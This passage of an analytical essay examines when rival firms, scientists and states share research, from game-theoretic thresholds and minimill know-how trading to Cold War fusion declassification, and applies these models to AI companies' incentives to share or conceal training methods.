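Evidence from biotechnology alliances broadly fits the idea that rivals share less as they approach the market. Erkal and Minehart cite a 1998 study by Lerner and Merges, which found that partners arranged most alliances at the earliest stages of research, before animal studies or clinical trials. But Erkal and Minehart acknowledge that small research firms may look for partners this early because they need money at that point.

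They also cite a 2004 study by Oxley and Sampson of alliances in electronics and telecommunications equipment, in which direct competitors were reluctant to add joint manufacturing or marketing to their joint research. This is better evidence of a rivalry effect because it concerns firms that compete for the same customers. It shows which activities rivals keep separate, but not whether they share less as a particular project advances.

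General Motors (GM) and Toyota began working together on hydrogen fuel cells in 1999 but ended this research as the technology approached the market. They spent much of 2005 discussing how to move from laboratory experiments towards commercial development, and considered a joint factory. According to The Auto Channel's *Toyota and GM end joint fuel-cell research* (2006), they could not agree on terms for sharing intellectual property. Just Auto reported that the technology was entering a "more proprietary development stage" and that GM's patents were part of the problem. The companies still extended their joint work on safety, traffic congestion and industry standards for two years.

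Yet GM later shared fuel-cell technology with a different rival, when the technology was even closer to market. In 2017 it announced an $85 million joint factory with Honda. SAE International's *Honda and GM pioneer new fuel cell manufacturing venture* (2017) reports that the two companies shared their intellectual property and said they owned more fuel-cell patents than any other carmakers. Toyota had already given competitors access to more than 5,600 of its patents. Fortune (2015) explained that Toyota wanted more carmakers to sell hydrogen cars so that a network of filling stations would develop.

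These cases can fit Erkal and Minehart's condition for the last stage, which is that firms gain by sharing right up to the finish if two sellers together earn at least as much as one. A company that sells hydrogen cars alone may find few buyers, because drivers have nowhere to refuel. Demand may still fall short with two sellers, and GM and Honda eventually closed their venture because, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Hydrogen Fuel Fallout*, demand had not grown fast enough. The history of fuel cells therefore does not support a simple rule that rivals stop sharing as they near the market. Their choice also depends on how much they expect to lose by splitting the market.

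### Which assumptions hold for AI

The assumption of an enforceable fee fits AI worst. AI companies rarely patent their intermediate results and usually keep training methods secret, which makes a fee hard to collect. Without a fee, the leader won't share even early on. In the first two-stage example, the leader loses 6.8 by giving away the first stage, while the follower gains 8.4. Jansen (2023), in *Share to Scare*, studies two competing producers that have no intellectual property rights and can copy at no cost. Sharing a technology sends the competitor a signal but also lets it use the technology, and usually at most one of the two firms shares. Erkal and Minehart's pattern could apply to AI companies only if the companies found another way to compensate each other, such as by exchanging findings.

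The lack of patents also makes concealment safer. A company that keeps a training method secret has little reason to fear that a rival will patent the method and forbid its use, so its position is roughly that of a firm with strong prior-use rights. If it also expects an enormous prize, both of Kim and Poggi's conditions for concealment hold.

But a company that releases its models cannot hide all its progress. Rivals can test a new model and may conclude that somebody has found a better method, even if they cannot identify it. They can then change their plans, as firm B did, and the company loses the bargaining advantage of secrecy even though its method remains secret. Concealment therefore probably helps the company most before a release, or if it uses the model only internally. Visible progress may also lead a rival to give up. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) cites work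 by Kocourek and Kováč on when this happens, though its own model concerns public warnings that make a rival speed up.

The assumption that every stage costs the same is also doubtful. Erkal and Minehart find that if a follower's second stage costs it much more than its first, the firms may share the result of the second stage but not the first. Sharing the first result would lead the follower to start expensive second-stage research, which it could avoid if the leader finished that stage first and then shared the result. The same could happen between AI companies if each generation of models cost more to train than the last and one company found the increase much harder to afford.

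AI companies also compete long before any finish. In the staged model, no firm earns anything until the whole project is complete, so an early lead is worth little. A company that can use a new training method in next year's product has much more to lose by sharing it, even if the most advanced systems are far away. An AI finding with no immediate commercial use is closer to an early stage in the model.

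The firms in Erkal and Minehart's model know how many stages remain, but AI companies have to rely on their own forecasts and may disagree about what would count as finishing. A company that comes to believe it is one or two results away from a decisive lead has reason to stop sharing immediately, even if it is mistaken. Its partner might expect many more years of research and still want to continue. An exchange could therefore end because one side changed its forecast, even if the technology and the value of the findings to the other side stayed the same.

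## Exchange that continues over many projects

If two laboratories race only once, neither faces consequences later for withholding a finding. If they expect to work on many projects, a laboratory that refuses to share now can lose the findings its rival would have sent later. The threat of that loss can keep both sharing without a contract, a fee or a court, as long as each cares enough about the later projects.

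### How much the future must count

Suppose the two equal laboratories from the single race compete in project after project, each a separate race with the same prize and delay cost. Each laboratory shares in the first project and keeps sharing until the other refuses, after which it never shares again. Game theorists call this a grim trigger strategy.

Whether the strategy works depends on the discount factor (δ), the value today of a payoff of 1 that would arrive one project later. It is below 1 because people prefer income sooner and because there may not be another project. If the chance of another project is 90 percent, and a laboratory values income from it at 95 percent of the same income now, δ is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

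A laboratory that always shares receives the reward (R) in every project, which is worth R/(1 − δ) today. One that withholds receives the temptation (T) now and the punishment (P) in every later project, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Sharing is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With a winner's margin of 12 and a delay cost of 3, T is 7, R is 5.25 and P is 4.5. Cheating brings an extra 1.75 once and then costs 0.75 in every later project, so δ must be at least 1.75/2.5, or 0.70. For other margins and delay costs, the single-race payoffs give a threshold of

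(2G − c) / (2(G + c))

| Winner's margin (G) | Gain from cheating once | Loss in each later project | Discount factor needed | Further projects needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 4.75 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 6.3 |
| 120 | 19.75 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 26.3 |

The last column assumes that the laboratories discount future income only because the projects may stop. Impatience makes the test harder to pass. If a new project starts every six months and both laboratories discount income at 10 percent a year, δ cannot exceed about 0.95. They then need a 73 percent chance of another project when the margin is 12, and a 91 percent chance when it is 30. When the margin is 120, even certainty that the projects will continue forever is not enough.

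Urgency lowers the threshold, because sharing saves more when the delay cost is higher. If the delay cost were 6 instead of 3, the threshold for a margin of 12 would fall from 0.70 to 0.50.

Meeting the threshold makes sharing possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each laboratory expects the other to withhold, both do best to withhold in every project, however patient they are. Each laboratory must also meet the threshold on its own, so one that doubts there will be a next project can end an exchange that the other would have continued.

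### One decisive prize, and the last round

Laboratories that would share on a series of modest projects can stop sharing when one project offers an unusually large prize. Suppose that δ is 0.9 and the margin is normally 12. A laboratory that cheats would lose future gains worth 6.75 today, which is enough to keep both sharing. Then a project with a margin of 120 comes along, after which margins will return to normal. Cheating on this project alone brings 19.75, so neither laboratory can trust the other to share. In this example, cheating is worthwhile on any single project with a margin above 42, or three and a half times the usual one.

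If both laboratories see the large prize coming, they can preserve the rest of the exchange by agreeing to withhold their findings on that project and resume sharing afterwards. Each loses only 0.75 by doing this. But they have to agree on which project is the exception, since otherwise a laboratory that withholds its findings will seem to the other to have broken its promise.

They can't do this if the large prize also ends the relationship. Suppose both know there will be exactly ten projects. In the tenth, neither has later findings to lose, so both withhold their own. They can foresee this during the ninth, when sharing can no longer earn them anything in the tenth, so they withhold then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier project, back to the first.

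This unravelling requires a known last round. If every project has a 10 percent chance of being the last, the laboratories always have a 90 percent chance of meeting again, and they can share throughout. A technology that would let its owner dominate the field therefore threatens cooperation in two ways, because the prize is unusually large and the loser may have nothing to offer afterwards. If both laboratories knew in advance which project would produce it, sharing could unravel long before that project.

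### Steelmakers who trained their rivals' workers

American steel minimills kept up this kind of exchange without contracts. Minimills melt scrap in electric furnaces instead of making steel from ore, and many of their products are so similar that firms compete largely on cost. Von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, interviewed managers at the four largest minimill firms and at six others he picked at random. Managers at all ten said their firms routinely traded process know-how with other firms, sometimes including direct rivals. Some suggested that he also talk to Quanex, which they knew behaved differently, and it was the only one of the 11 firms that did not trade.

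The know-how consisted mostly of small improvements in equipment and technique. One firm was testing a flatter furnace roof that it expected to speed up loading, and others modified their rollers to make better or different shapes. Some firms trained a competitor's workers for free or sent their own people to help set up unfamiliar equipment.

The firms kept no tally of the know-how they shared, but they expected a return. Managers at Bayou Steel and Chaparral both told von Hippel that the exchange "must be reciprocal", and firms offered valuable know-how only to those who could offer similarly valuable know-how in return. As von Hippel describes such networks in general, an engineer with a problem phones a suitable contact at another firm. The contact helps if the information is useful but not crucial and the caller seems likely to be useful later, but refuses if the information seems vital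 to their own firm's competitive position.

Von Hippel explains the pattern by comparing what know-how earns a firm when a rival also has it with the extra it earns when the rival does not. Suppose that each of two mills has a technique worth 10 to any mill that uses it, plus another 2 to its owner if the rival lacks it. Each mill has 20 if they swap techniques and 12 if neither shares. If only one shares, it has 10 and the other has 22. To keep swapping, they need a discount factor of at least the extra divided by the shared value, here 2/10, or 0.2. If the extra were 9, they would need 0.9. If it were more than 10, both would be better off keeping their secrets.

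His own condition is that the shared value exceeds the extra, which is enough only for firms that are very patient and almost sure to meet again. The minimills probably passed the stricter test easily, because a competent engineer with enough time could work out most of this know-how independently, so keeping it secret would have given little lasting advantage.

Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they normally exchanged know-how freely too. When an important government contract was coming up, they stopped trading anything that might affect who won, then traded the same know-how again after the award. Rivals had no time to work it out themselves before the deadline, so keeping it secret gave a firm a bigger advantage than usual. The engineers could resume trading because both sides recognised the contract as an exception and the losing firm was still there to trade with.

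Some know-how was worth much more to a minimill than the flatter roof. One firm that was generally open kept a rolling technique to itself for several years and earned an extra $140 per ton, when ordinary wire rod cost about $284 per ton to make. It apparently lost this advantage when its production staff explained the technique to a competitor at an industry meeting, which infuriated its sales department. Engineers who trade know-how don't bear all of the resulting losses to their firm, and they may gain personally by helping a possible future employer. Some exchanges that look like a firm's strategy may therefore be its staff giving away its know-how.

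Von Hippel's evidence comes from the firms' own accounts, which he could not check. Not every firm or industry traded know-how this way. Quanex said it had nothing to learn from the minimills and that its real competitors made specialty steel, where secrecy was normal. Makers of powdered metals also traded little or nothing. Oil and chemical firms, whose know-how is typically worth a great deal, preferred formal licences.

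### Answering a request and speaking in public

Academic scientists compete to be first to a discovery rather than for sales, but they too have to decide whether to help a rival who may help them later. In *Sharing Among Competing Researchers*, Haeussler, Jiang and colleagues (2011) distinguish between deciding whether to give one colleague the data, methods or materials they request, such as a cell line, and deciding whether to present unpublished results to everyone, for example at a conference.

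In their model, a request for help creates a prisoner's dilemma. Helping takes some effort and makes the other researcher more likely to win the prize, so in a single encounter nobody helps. If the two expect to meet again, each can help as long as the other does. For this to work, the number of further rounds they expect must be at least the gain from refusing once divided by the loss in each later round. For the two laboratories with a margin of 12, this ratio is 1.75/0.75, which gives the 2.3 further projects in the table.

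A public talk can benefit the speaker even if no listener ever returns the favour, because the speaker may receive useful comments and credit for part of the solution. But a listener who has solved another part may finish first and not acknowledge the speaker. In the model, only a third researcher who knows both pieces of work can expose the omission, so in a field of two researchers the winner never gives credit.

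Suppose the speaker has solved a third of the problem, and a winner who is exposed loses the prize and an equal amount in reputation. The winner then gives credit only if the chance of exposure is above one in six. If each onlooker has a 5 percent chance of noticing, there must be at least four onlookers, so the field must have at least six researchers, including the speaker and the winner.

Haeussler and her co-authors tested these ideas with a survey of 1,173 bioscientists at public institutions in Germany and the United Kingdom. Scientists who saw more competition in their field were less willing to answer requests and less willing to present openly, and the two effects did not differ significantly. Those who thought patents important for their reputation were also less willing to do either, especially to present openly. Larger teams were more willing to answer requests but less willing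 to present openly, perhaps because they could get comments from their own members.

Professors, who nearly always had tenure, were more willing than other scientists to answer requests, but no more willing to present their work. Haeussler and colleagues suggest that scientists without tenure look ahead only as far as their tenure decision. This fits the theory of repeated exchange, but competition for tenure would also make these scientists less willing to answer requests. If the time left for exchange is decisive, age should matter too. It had no significant effect, although only 6 percent of the sample were over 60.

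*Specific and General Information Sharing Among Academic Scientists* (Haeussler, Jiang and colleagues, 2009), an earlier version of the work, estimated a 26 percent chance that a typical respondent would give the most open answer to a question about sharing publicly, and a 12 percent chance for sharing on request. Some of the questions about requests seem to have asked whether respondents expected comments or information in return, and the researchers scored that expectation as reluctance. The 12 percent figure may therefore be low partly because many scientists share only with those who reciprocate. The survey measured attitudes, so it can't show how often scientists refused requests.

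### Exchange between paid players

Laboratory experiments can record refusals to cooperate, which firms and scientists rarely report. In experimental patent races where players could cooperate on research, those who started level often did. Cooperation was less common when one player had a head start, and it typically broke down near the finish when the prize was small. This matches the unravelling Deck and Erkal found in their staged races, and it should happen when players can see the last round coming. But each race had only one prize, so these experiments are better at testing how cooperation ends than whether future prizes can sustain it.

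Ganglmair and Holcomb's experiment, in which two players took turns sharing ideas, had no fixed last round. The exchange ended when a player failed to produce a new idea or kept one back. In the underlying model, p is the chance that the next player will have an idea, and each idea is worth a fraction β of the one before. A number between 0 and 1, θ, measures how much of a player's payoff comes from being ahead. Once the exchange has begun, players can keep sharing if

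pβ ≥ θ

Here pβ acts as the discount factor, since it falls when the exchange is more likely to end or when later ideas are worth less. If p is 0.9 and β is 0.8, players can keep sharing as long as θ is at most 0.72.

Players who met the condition still needed to believe that the other player would share. Ganglmair and Holcomb found that this belief was the best predictor of whether a player continued. *Expectations of Reciprocity when Competitors Share Information* (Ganglmair, Holcomb and Myung, 2019), which reports an earlier experiment with a similar game, found that beliefs about a rival's willingness to return an idea mattered more than the rival's ability to do so. A laboratory may therefore gain more by convincing its partner that it will reciprocate than by showing how productive it is.

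Some people also share knowledge when no future exchange depends on it. Gächter, von Krogh and Haefliger (2006), in *Private-Collective Innovation and the Fragility of Knowledge Sharing*, had 228 students play 16 different sharing games, each only once and without learning what the other player had done. One player moved first, and the other chose in advance how to respond to either move. Sending knowledge cost nothing, but in most of the games at least one player could earn more by keeping its own knowledge after receiving the other's. Purely selfish players could both share only in games where the second player could not gain this way, and even then they might both refuse. In some of the games, the students shared much more than this predicts.

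Gächter and colleagues attribute part of the difference to social preferences, such as a concern for fairness. High rates of sharing in the repeated experiments may have the same cause, so they are weak evidence about agents that care only about their own payoffs. How sharing changes as the finish approaches or the stakes rise is better evidence, because a concern for fairness alone would not obviously produce those changes.

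### Refusals that go unnoticed

All the thresholds so far are for laboratories that always know when a partner has withheld something. If a laboratory notices only half the time, the two equal laboratories need a discount factor of 0.82 instead of 0.70, and if it notices one time in ten, they need 0.96. A delay in noticing would raise the threshold further.

Engineers who trade know-how can partly tell whether a partner is holding back, because they ask about a particular difficulty and soon find out whether the advice works. Scientists who request a cell line usually know that it exists, so they notice if a partner withholds it. But a laboratory cannot ask for a finding it has never heard of, so a partner can answer every question honestly and still keep its best result secret. The threat to stop sharing therefore protects an exchange of known results much better than it enforces a promise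 to disclose everything.

The opposite problem arises when a method fails in another laboratory for innocent reasons, which the recipient may mistake for a trick. If that happened in one project out of 20, two partners who never forgave an apparent refusal would stop sharing after 20 projects on average. A milder threat can be enough to deter cheating. When δ is 0.9 and refusals are always visible, a partner can deter cheating at a margin of 12 by threatening to withhold its own findings for three projects before sharing again, but two projects would be too few.

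### More than two partners

Adding a laboratory to the group can make sharing easier to sustain. Suppose a third laboratory joins the two equal ones with a finding of its own and, as before, each finding a laboratory receives adds 1 to its rate of success. If all three stop sharing after any refusal, the minimum discount factor needed to sustain sharing falls from 0.70 to 0.61, because a laboratory that refuses to share would now lose two findings in every later project.

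But all the members have to learn of a refusal and agree on who was to blame. In a laboratory game with real payments, reputation led people to share more only when each had few connections. Larger groups also leak know-how. A firm that receives it can trade it to others, so help for a distant partner may reach a direct rival. Some minimill managers avoided helping rivals directly but knew they could not prevent their know-how from reaching them through other firms. Von Hippel suggests that firms may form clubs, for example by trading with domestic firms but not foreign ones. A club can punish a member by excluding it, but firms already outside the club have no favours to lose if they obtain its secrets.

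### When one partner has more to give

Partners do not need to gain equally every time. In the earlier example of unequal findings, each laboratory expected 4.5 without a swap. After a swap, the laboratory with the more useful finding expected 3.33 and the other expected 7.33. If the same laboratory always has the more useful finding, it is better off when the exchange stops, so threatening to stop cannot persuade it to share. If chance decides in each project which laboratory has the more useful finding, both can expect 5.33 on average from swapping. They can then keep sharing if δ is at least 0.76, only slightly more than equal partners need. This may be why the minimills could share without keeping exact accounts.

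If one player starts with many more ideas than the other, an exchange that would have lasted may never begin. In the model behind Ganglmair and Holcomb's experiment, the player with more ideas must share all of them to begin. With p at 0.9 and β at 0.8, a player with one idea will begin if θ is at most 0.72. With three ideas the limit is 0.40, and with five it is 0.24. After that first step, the limit is 0.72 for both players, whatever the original difference. Ganglmair and Holcomb therefore suggest beginning with pilot projects or disclosing knowledge in phases. A leading laboratory would then have less to lose in the first step, but only if it expects the follower to produce findings of its own.

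A follower with no findings to share can still offer to copy less. In *Rational parasites*, Benoît, Galbiati and Henry (2013) model an innovator that repeatedly faces the same imitators without patent protection. The imitators limit their copying because the innovator would otherwise stop investing and leave them with nothing new to copy. The innovator may even invest more than it would with a patent, since it has to keep the imitators satisfied enough to limit their copying.

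## How rival states have shared research, and the problem of relative gains

Some scholars of international relations expect states to refuse exchanges that companies would accept, because a state that helps a rival may be strengthening a future enemy, while a company risks losing sales. A state may refuse even an exchange that would benefit both sides, because its rival would benefit more.

### Counting a rival's gain as a loss

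Relative gains are gains measured against the rival's gains instead of on their own. A simple way to include them is to suppose that a state values any outcome at

own payoff − k × rival's payoff

where k is 0 for a state that looks only at its own payoff, and 1 for a state that cares only about the difference between the two.

For the two equal competitors in the single race, exchanging findings raised each payoff by a quarter of the delay cost (c). If a state subtracts k times its rival's gain from its own gain, it values this exchange at (1 − k)c/4. At k = 1 that value is zero, so the state has no reason to exchange findings with an equal, however much time both would save.

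An exchange becomes harder to sustain well before k reaches 1, because a state that cheats values its rival's loss as well as its own gain. The table uses the same winner's margin (12) and delay cost (3) as before. The last column shows how much both states must care about the next project for the threat of ending the exchange to deter cheating.

| k | Value of exchanging findings | Gain from cheating once | Discount factor needed |
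|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 2.31 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 2.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 3.44 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Concern for relative gains can also create a dilemma where there was none. When the winner's margin was only 1, the same race was a game of harmony, in which each side gained by sharing whether or not the other did. If k is above 0.2, a state would rather withhold its finding from a rival that shares. If k is above 0.5, it would rather withhold whether or not the rival shares, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

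Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that concerns about relative gains seriously limit cooperation between states. He was defending realism, which starts from the premise that no authority stands above states. His opponents, the liberal institutionalists, accepted this premise but thought that international institutions could still help states cooperate. In his reply, which Lieshout (1992) quotes in *Neo-institutional realism*, Grieco argued that a state's main goal in any relationship is to prevent others from improving their relative position, so it will give up even a large gain if it expects its partner to gain more.

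Grieco's own formula subtracts k times the gap between the two payoffs, rather than k times the rival's whole payoff. In Lieshout's example, a state expects 25 from an arrangement that would give its partner 60. The gap is 35, so if k is 0.7, the state values the arrangement at 25 − 24.5 = 0.5 and joins. If k were 0.8, it would refuse.

When two states gain equally, the exchange keeps its full value in Grieco's formula, however large k is. A k of 1 in his formula has the same effect on a state's choices as a k of one half in the simpler formula, and no finite k in his matches the effect of a k of 1 in the simpler one. So even in Grieco's formula, fear of relative loss rules out an exchange only when the gains are unequal enough.

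A payment can make an unequal exchange more equal, but the two sides have less room to bargain when they care about relative gains. In the earlier example of unequal findings, a swap left one side 1.17 worse off and the other 2.83 better off, so both gained if the payment was between those amounts. If both sides have a k of 0.5 in the simpler formula, the payment must be between 1.72 and 2.28. If k is 1, they can agree only on a payment of exactly 2, and each values that deal at zero.

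Lieshout also objects that Grieco ignores what happens to a state if it refuses to cooperate. A state that would otherwise face certain destruction by a common enemy will accept an alliance even if its ally gains far more. He adds that a state will not join an arrangement that leaves it worse off than before just because its partner would lose even more.

### When an advantage can become force

Neither formula explains why a state should care about its rival's gain. The political scientist Robert Powell addressed this question in articles from 1991 and 1994. According to *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), Powell thought both sides had been arguing about what to assume states want, which no observation of their behaviour could settle. He treated concern for relative gains as a result of the dangers states face. A state has to worry about a rival's gains if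 the rival could easily turn its advantage into force, but it can take its own gain and ignore the difference if war would be too damaging to be worth starting.

Suppose two states divide a territory worth 20 equally and can exchange research worth 2 to state A and 8 to state B. B could use its larger gain to strengthen its army, which would give it a 60 percent chance of winning the whole territory in a war. If a war would do each side damage worth 4, B would expect 12 − 4 = 8 from fighting, which is less than the 10 it already has. B therefore keeps the peace, and A can safely accept the exchange. If the damage to each side would be only 1, B would expect 11 from fighting and would attack. A would then expect 7 from the territory instead of 10. This loss of 3 is larger than the 2 it would gain from the exchange, so A refuses.

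State A is self-interested in both cases, because it gives B's payoff no weight for its own sake. But when war would do little damage, it acts like a state with a k above one quarter. This is a better explanation than a fixed k because it can account for a state that shares one technology with a rival and hides another from it in the same year.

*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* goes further and argues that anything important enough to fight over can be divided, so a better share for one side is always a worse share for the other. This is true of a border, one of its examples, but not of a research finding, because a state that shares a finding still has it, and both states may finish sooner. The argument applies better to whatever the winner of a race receives. The article also points out that a repeated prisoner's dilemma makes sense only if neither player can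 eliminate the other. A technology that allowed one state to disarm its rival would therefore end the exchange of research, just as a known last project does between companies.

### What a third state changes

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states. But he finds that this concern matters much less when there are more than two states, or when the states would not be in a prisoner's dilemma if they cared only about their own gains.

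In the earlier race, a third competitor can make sharing worthwhile for states that care about relative gains. If three equal states compete for the prize of 12, with a delay cost of 3, and two of them swap findings, each partner's expected payoff rises from 3 to 4.2, while the outsider's falls from 3 to 1.8. If k is 1, each partner subtracts the full payoffs of both rivals from its own. The other partner's gain of 1.2 and the outsider's loss of 1.2 cancel out, so each partner values the exchange at its own gain of 1.2. With only two states, the exchange was worthless at the same k. Each partner could still do better by taking the other's finding and giving nothing, so the two would need some way to prevent cheating.

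This result depends on whom the states fear. If a state fears only its partner, the outsider's loss does not matter to it and the exchange is worthless again. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System*, argues that the usual analysis of adding states rests on two inaccurate assumptions. Snidal himself accepts that relative gains may still affect who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each feared the other far more than anyone else, so a hundred other countries would not have made an exchange between them much safer.

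### Fusion as a military secret

The two blocs nevertheless shared research in one large field, nuclear fusion. Fusion, which powers the Sun, releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, such as those of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. A fusion reactor has to heat a thin gas into a plasma, a mixture of electrically charged particles, and hold it away from the walls with magnetic fields.

The first aim of fusion research was mainly to make material for bombs, according to *On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion* (Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov, 2001). In 1951 the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov calculated that a reactor he was designing could make up to 100 grams of tritium a day, or 8 kilograms of uranium-233, either of which weapons designers could use.

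British physicists at first discussed their fusion work freely. In early 1950 the police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre, for spying for the Soviet Union. Harwell's director, John Cockcroft, then pressed for secrecy because a fusion device might produce enough neutrons to turn ordinary uranium into plutonium. Hendry and Lawson (1993), in *Fusion Research in the UK 1945*, describe an internal paper that recommended keeping the new work secret for at least as long as a powerful reactor seemed practical.

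Secrecy immediately hampered the British programme. The physicist George Thomson withdrew a substantial paper he had already submitted for publication. Two researchers at Imperial College London did not want to do classified work and moved to other projects, which ended one line of experiments. Yet secrecy could not have hidden much, because the Americans already knew about the research, and Hendry and Lawson think the Soviet Union almost certainly knew about it from Fuchs.

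Soviet secrecy was even stricter. Shafranov and his co-authors report that even some top-secret documents used code words, calling plasma "goo", temperature "altitude" and a magnetic field a "jet". One prominent theorist lost his job because he knew someone who had once emigrated.

Without reliable information, governments reacted to rumours. In March 1951 Argentina's president, Juan Perón, announced that a scientist working for him had achieved controlled fusion. The claim was false, but it helped persuade the American and Soviet governments to start official programmes within months.

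### From Harwell to Geneva

By 1955 the link between fusion reactors and weapons had weakened. Both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs and could make bomb material in ordinary nuclear reactors, while fusion research had stalled. Soviet plasmas rarely exceeded about 300,000 degrees, but a reactor would need more than 100 million. Igor Kurchatov, who ran the Soviet nuclear programme, then decided that his country should declassify its fusion research. He began with a large conference inside the Soviet Union. It was still secret, but it introduced the subject to many scientists who had never heard of it.

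In April 1956 Kurchatov accompanied the Soviet leaders Nikita Khrushchev and Nikolai Bulganin to Britain and lectured to about 300 physicists at Harwell. He described Soviet experiments with pinches, in which a strong electric current creates a magnetic field that squeezes the plasma. He said some of the experiments had produced neutrons and X-rays, and admitted that his colleagues could not explain everything they had seen. His audience learned that Soviet scientists had been doing much the same research as they had.

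*60 years ago* (2016), published by ITER, the international reactor project that later grew out of this research, finds no satisfactory explanation of Kurchatov's motives in archives or memoirs. It suggests that he probably thought no country could solve the problem alone, and that he enjoyed showing that Soviet science was at least as advanced as British science. The first motive is the speed effect, since other countries' results could help solve a problem that was delaying everyone, although Kurchatov did not explicitly call for collaboration. The second is a concern for relative standing, which here favoured disclosure because a state can gain prestige only from results that others know about.

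Nobody was obliged to reply to the lecture. Hansard (1956), the record of British parliamentary debates, shows that one member of parliament asked whether Britain could now publish equivalent information, and that two weeks later the minister R. A. Butler said Kurchatov's address did not require any special acceleration of the release of British research. In Washington, some officials suspected the lecture was a trick to make politically naive physicists give away secrets.

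Kurchatov could safely go first because he revealed little that could hurt his country. The British already knew most of the physics, and the detailed Soviet reports, including the reactor designs by Sakharov and his colleague Igor Tamm, remained secret. Even Vitaly Shafranov, who had worked at Kurchatov's institute since 1952, could not read all of those reports until 1958.

Scientists from the two blocs then began to exchange results without saying what the results were for. Soviet physicists spoke at an astrophysics meeting in Stockholm in 1956. At a conference on ionised gases in Venice in 1957, researchers from several countries presented work from their fusion programmes, but only one openly connected his paper with fusion. Those working on the same problem could recognise one another from the content of the talks.

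In January 1958 British scientists announced that ZETA, a large machine at Harwell, had reached a temperature of about 3 million degrees, but the plasma had not been that hot. Shafranov and a colleague had to work out from newspaper reports what kind of machine it was, and guessed wrong. Their mistaken analysis still helped with the design of a Soviet machine called T-3.

Full disclosure came with a United Nations conference in Geneva in September 1958. The United States and Britain declassified their fusion programmes just before it opened, and the Soviet Union published four volumes of its own reports. Scientists from 11 countries submitted 109 papers on fusion, including 65 from the United States, 14 from the Soviet Union and 9 from Britain. The three countries contributed unequally, but each had developed its own way to confine plasma, and none had a working reactor to protect.

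Sharing research also carried the risk that everyone would copy the same idea. The most admired design at Geneva was the American stellarator, which twists the magnetic field with external coils. Kurchatov was so impressed that he urged his engineers to build one instead of T-3, a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak that combines a strong magnetic field with an electric current in the plasma. Shafranov and another theorist compared the two designs and argued that the tokamak would have a wider chamber and could carry more current. They saved T-3, which turned out to be the better machine of its time.

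The governments kept their hydrogen bomb designs secret throughout. These bombs use a fission explosion to compress their fuel in an instant, and researchers learn little about how to do that from studying a thin plasma in a magnetic field. Fusion research more relevant to weapons stayed secret much longer. The United States did not declassify much of its work on compressing small pellets of fuel with lasers until 1993, although scientists had long hoped to generate electricity that way too.

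### A British measurement in Moscow

In 1968 Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet fusion programme, reported that T-3 had reached about 10 million degrees and had held its plasma for more than a hundredth of a second. That confinement time was ten times longer than any other fusion machine had achieved, according to ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer*. Many Western physicists did not believe the results. They had also doubted earlier Soviet reports, and the ZETA mistake had shown how easily a team could misread its own plasma.

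Artsimovich invited a British team to measure the plasma's temperature. Scientists at Culham, Britain's fusion laboratory, had spent five years developing a way to do this by shining a laser through the plasma. Fast electrons spread the wavelengths of the light more widely than slow ones do, so the spread shows how hot the electrons are. The Soviet side could have its figures confirmed, and the British side could test its method on a remarkable machine.

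Four scientists and a technician took five tons of equipment to Moscow in the spring of 1969. They had to open the T3 tokamak to fit windows for their laser, and they had to protect their instruments from vibration, so they saw far more of the machine than a published paper would have shown them. By early August they had aimed the laser at 88 bursts of plasma. *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969) reported temperatures from about 1 million to 10 million degrees. These matched the results of other methods where the team could compare them.

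The Soviet Union lost its lead almost immediately because of the exchange. Princeton's plasma laboratory decided to convert its largest stellarator into a tokamak, and ITER reports that the new machine matched T-3's results six months later. Laboratories in France, Germany and Japan also built tokamaks. Soviet scientists gained recognition and years of foreign research on their design, and their rivals learned which type of machine to build.

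This is difficult to explain if states always try to stop their rivals from catching up. Grieco could answer that the two sides gained roughly equally if prestige counts as a gain, but nobody can measure prestige well enough to test this. A simpler explanation, following Powell, is that an American tokamak posed no military threat to the Soviet Union. Soviet officials were less generous when they saw a political disadvantage. They ordered the physicist Mikhail Ioffe to refuse an American prize for his work on plasma stability, which damaged his relations with foreign colleagues.

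The project that became ITER began in 1985, when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed an international fusion reactor to the American president Ronald Reagan. The Soviet Union, the United States, the European Community and Japan started designing it together in 1988. The United States left the project in the late 1990s and returned in 2003. China, South Korea and India joined later, and all the members signed the present agreement in 2006.

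Europe pays almost half the cost of building ITER, a tokamak in southern France, and each of the other six members pays about 9 percent. The members contribute mostly by supplying parts made by their own industries, and every member can use all the scientific results. Members can accept such unequal terms more easily when nobody expects to sell electricity from the machine. In 2024 ITER's managers postponed the start of research to 2034, so the members are far from the stage at which commercial partners tend to stop sharing.

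### Sharing the bomb with an ally

The United States and Britain shared much more dangerous knowledge than the two blocs did, but not steadily. In 1941 a British committee concluded that a uranium bomb was possible, and the government sent the committee's report to Washington. When President Franklin Roosevelt proposed a joint effort that autumn, British officials responded coolly, partly because they thought they were ahead. By the end of 1942 the American project was far larger, and its leaders began to restrict what Britain could learn. They suspected that Britain wanted the knowledge for its postwar nuclear industry.

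Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, settled the dispute in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. Each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, and to get the other's consent before using it against anyone else or passing on information about it. Churchill also agreed to let the American president decide what commercial advantage Britain would receive. British scientists then joined the American project, and one of them, Fuchs, passed what he learned to Moscow.

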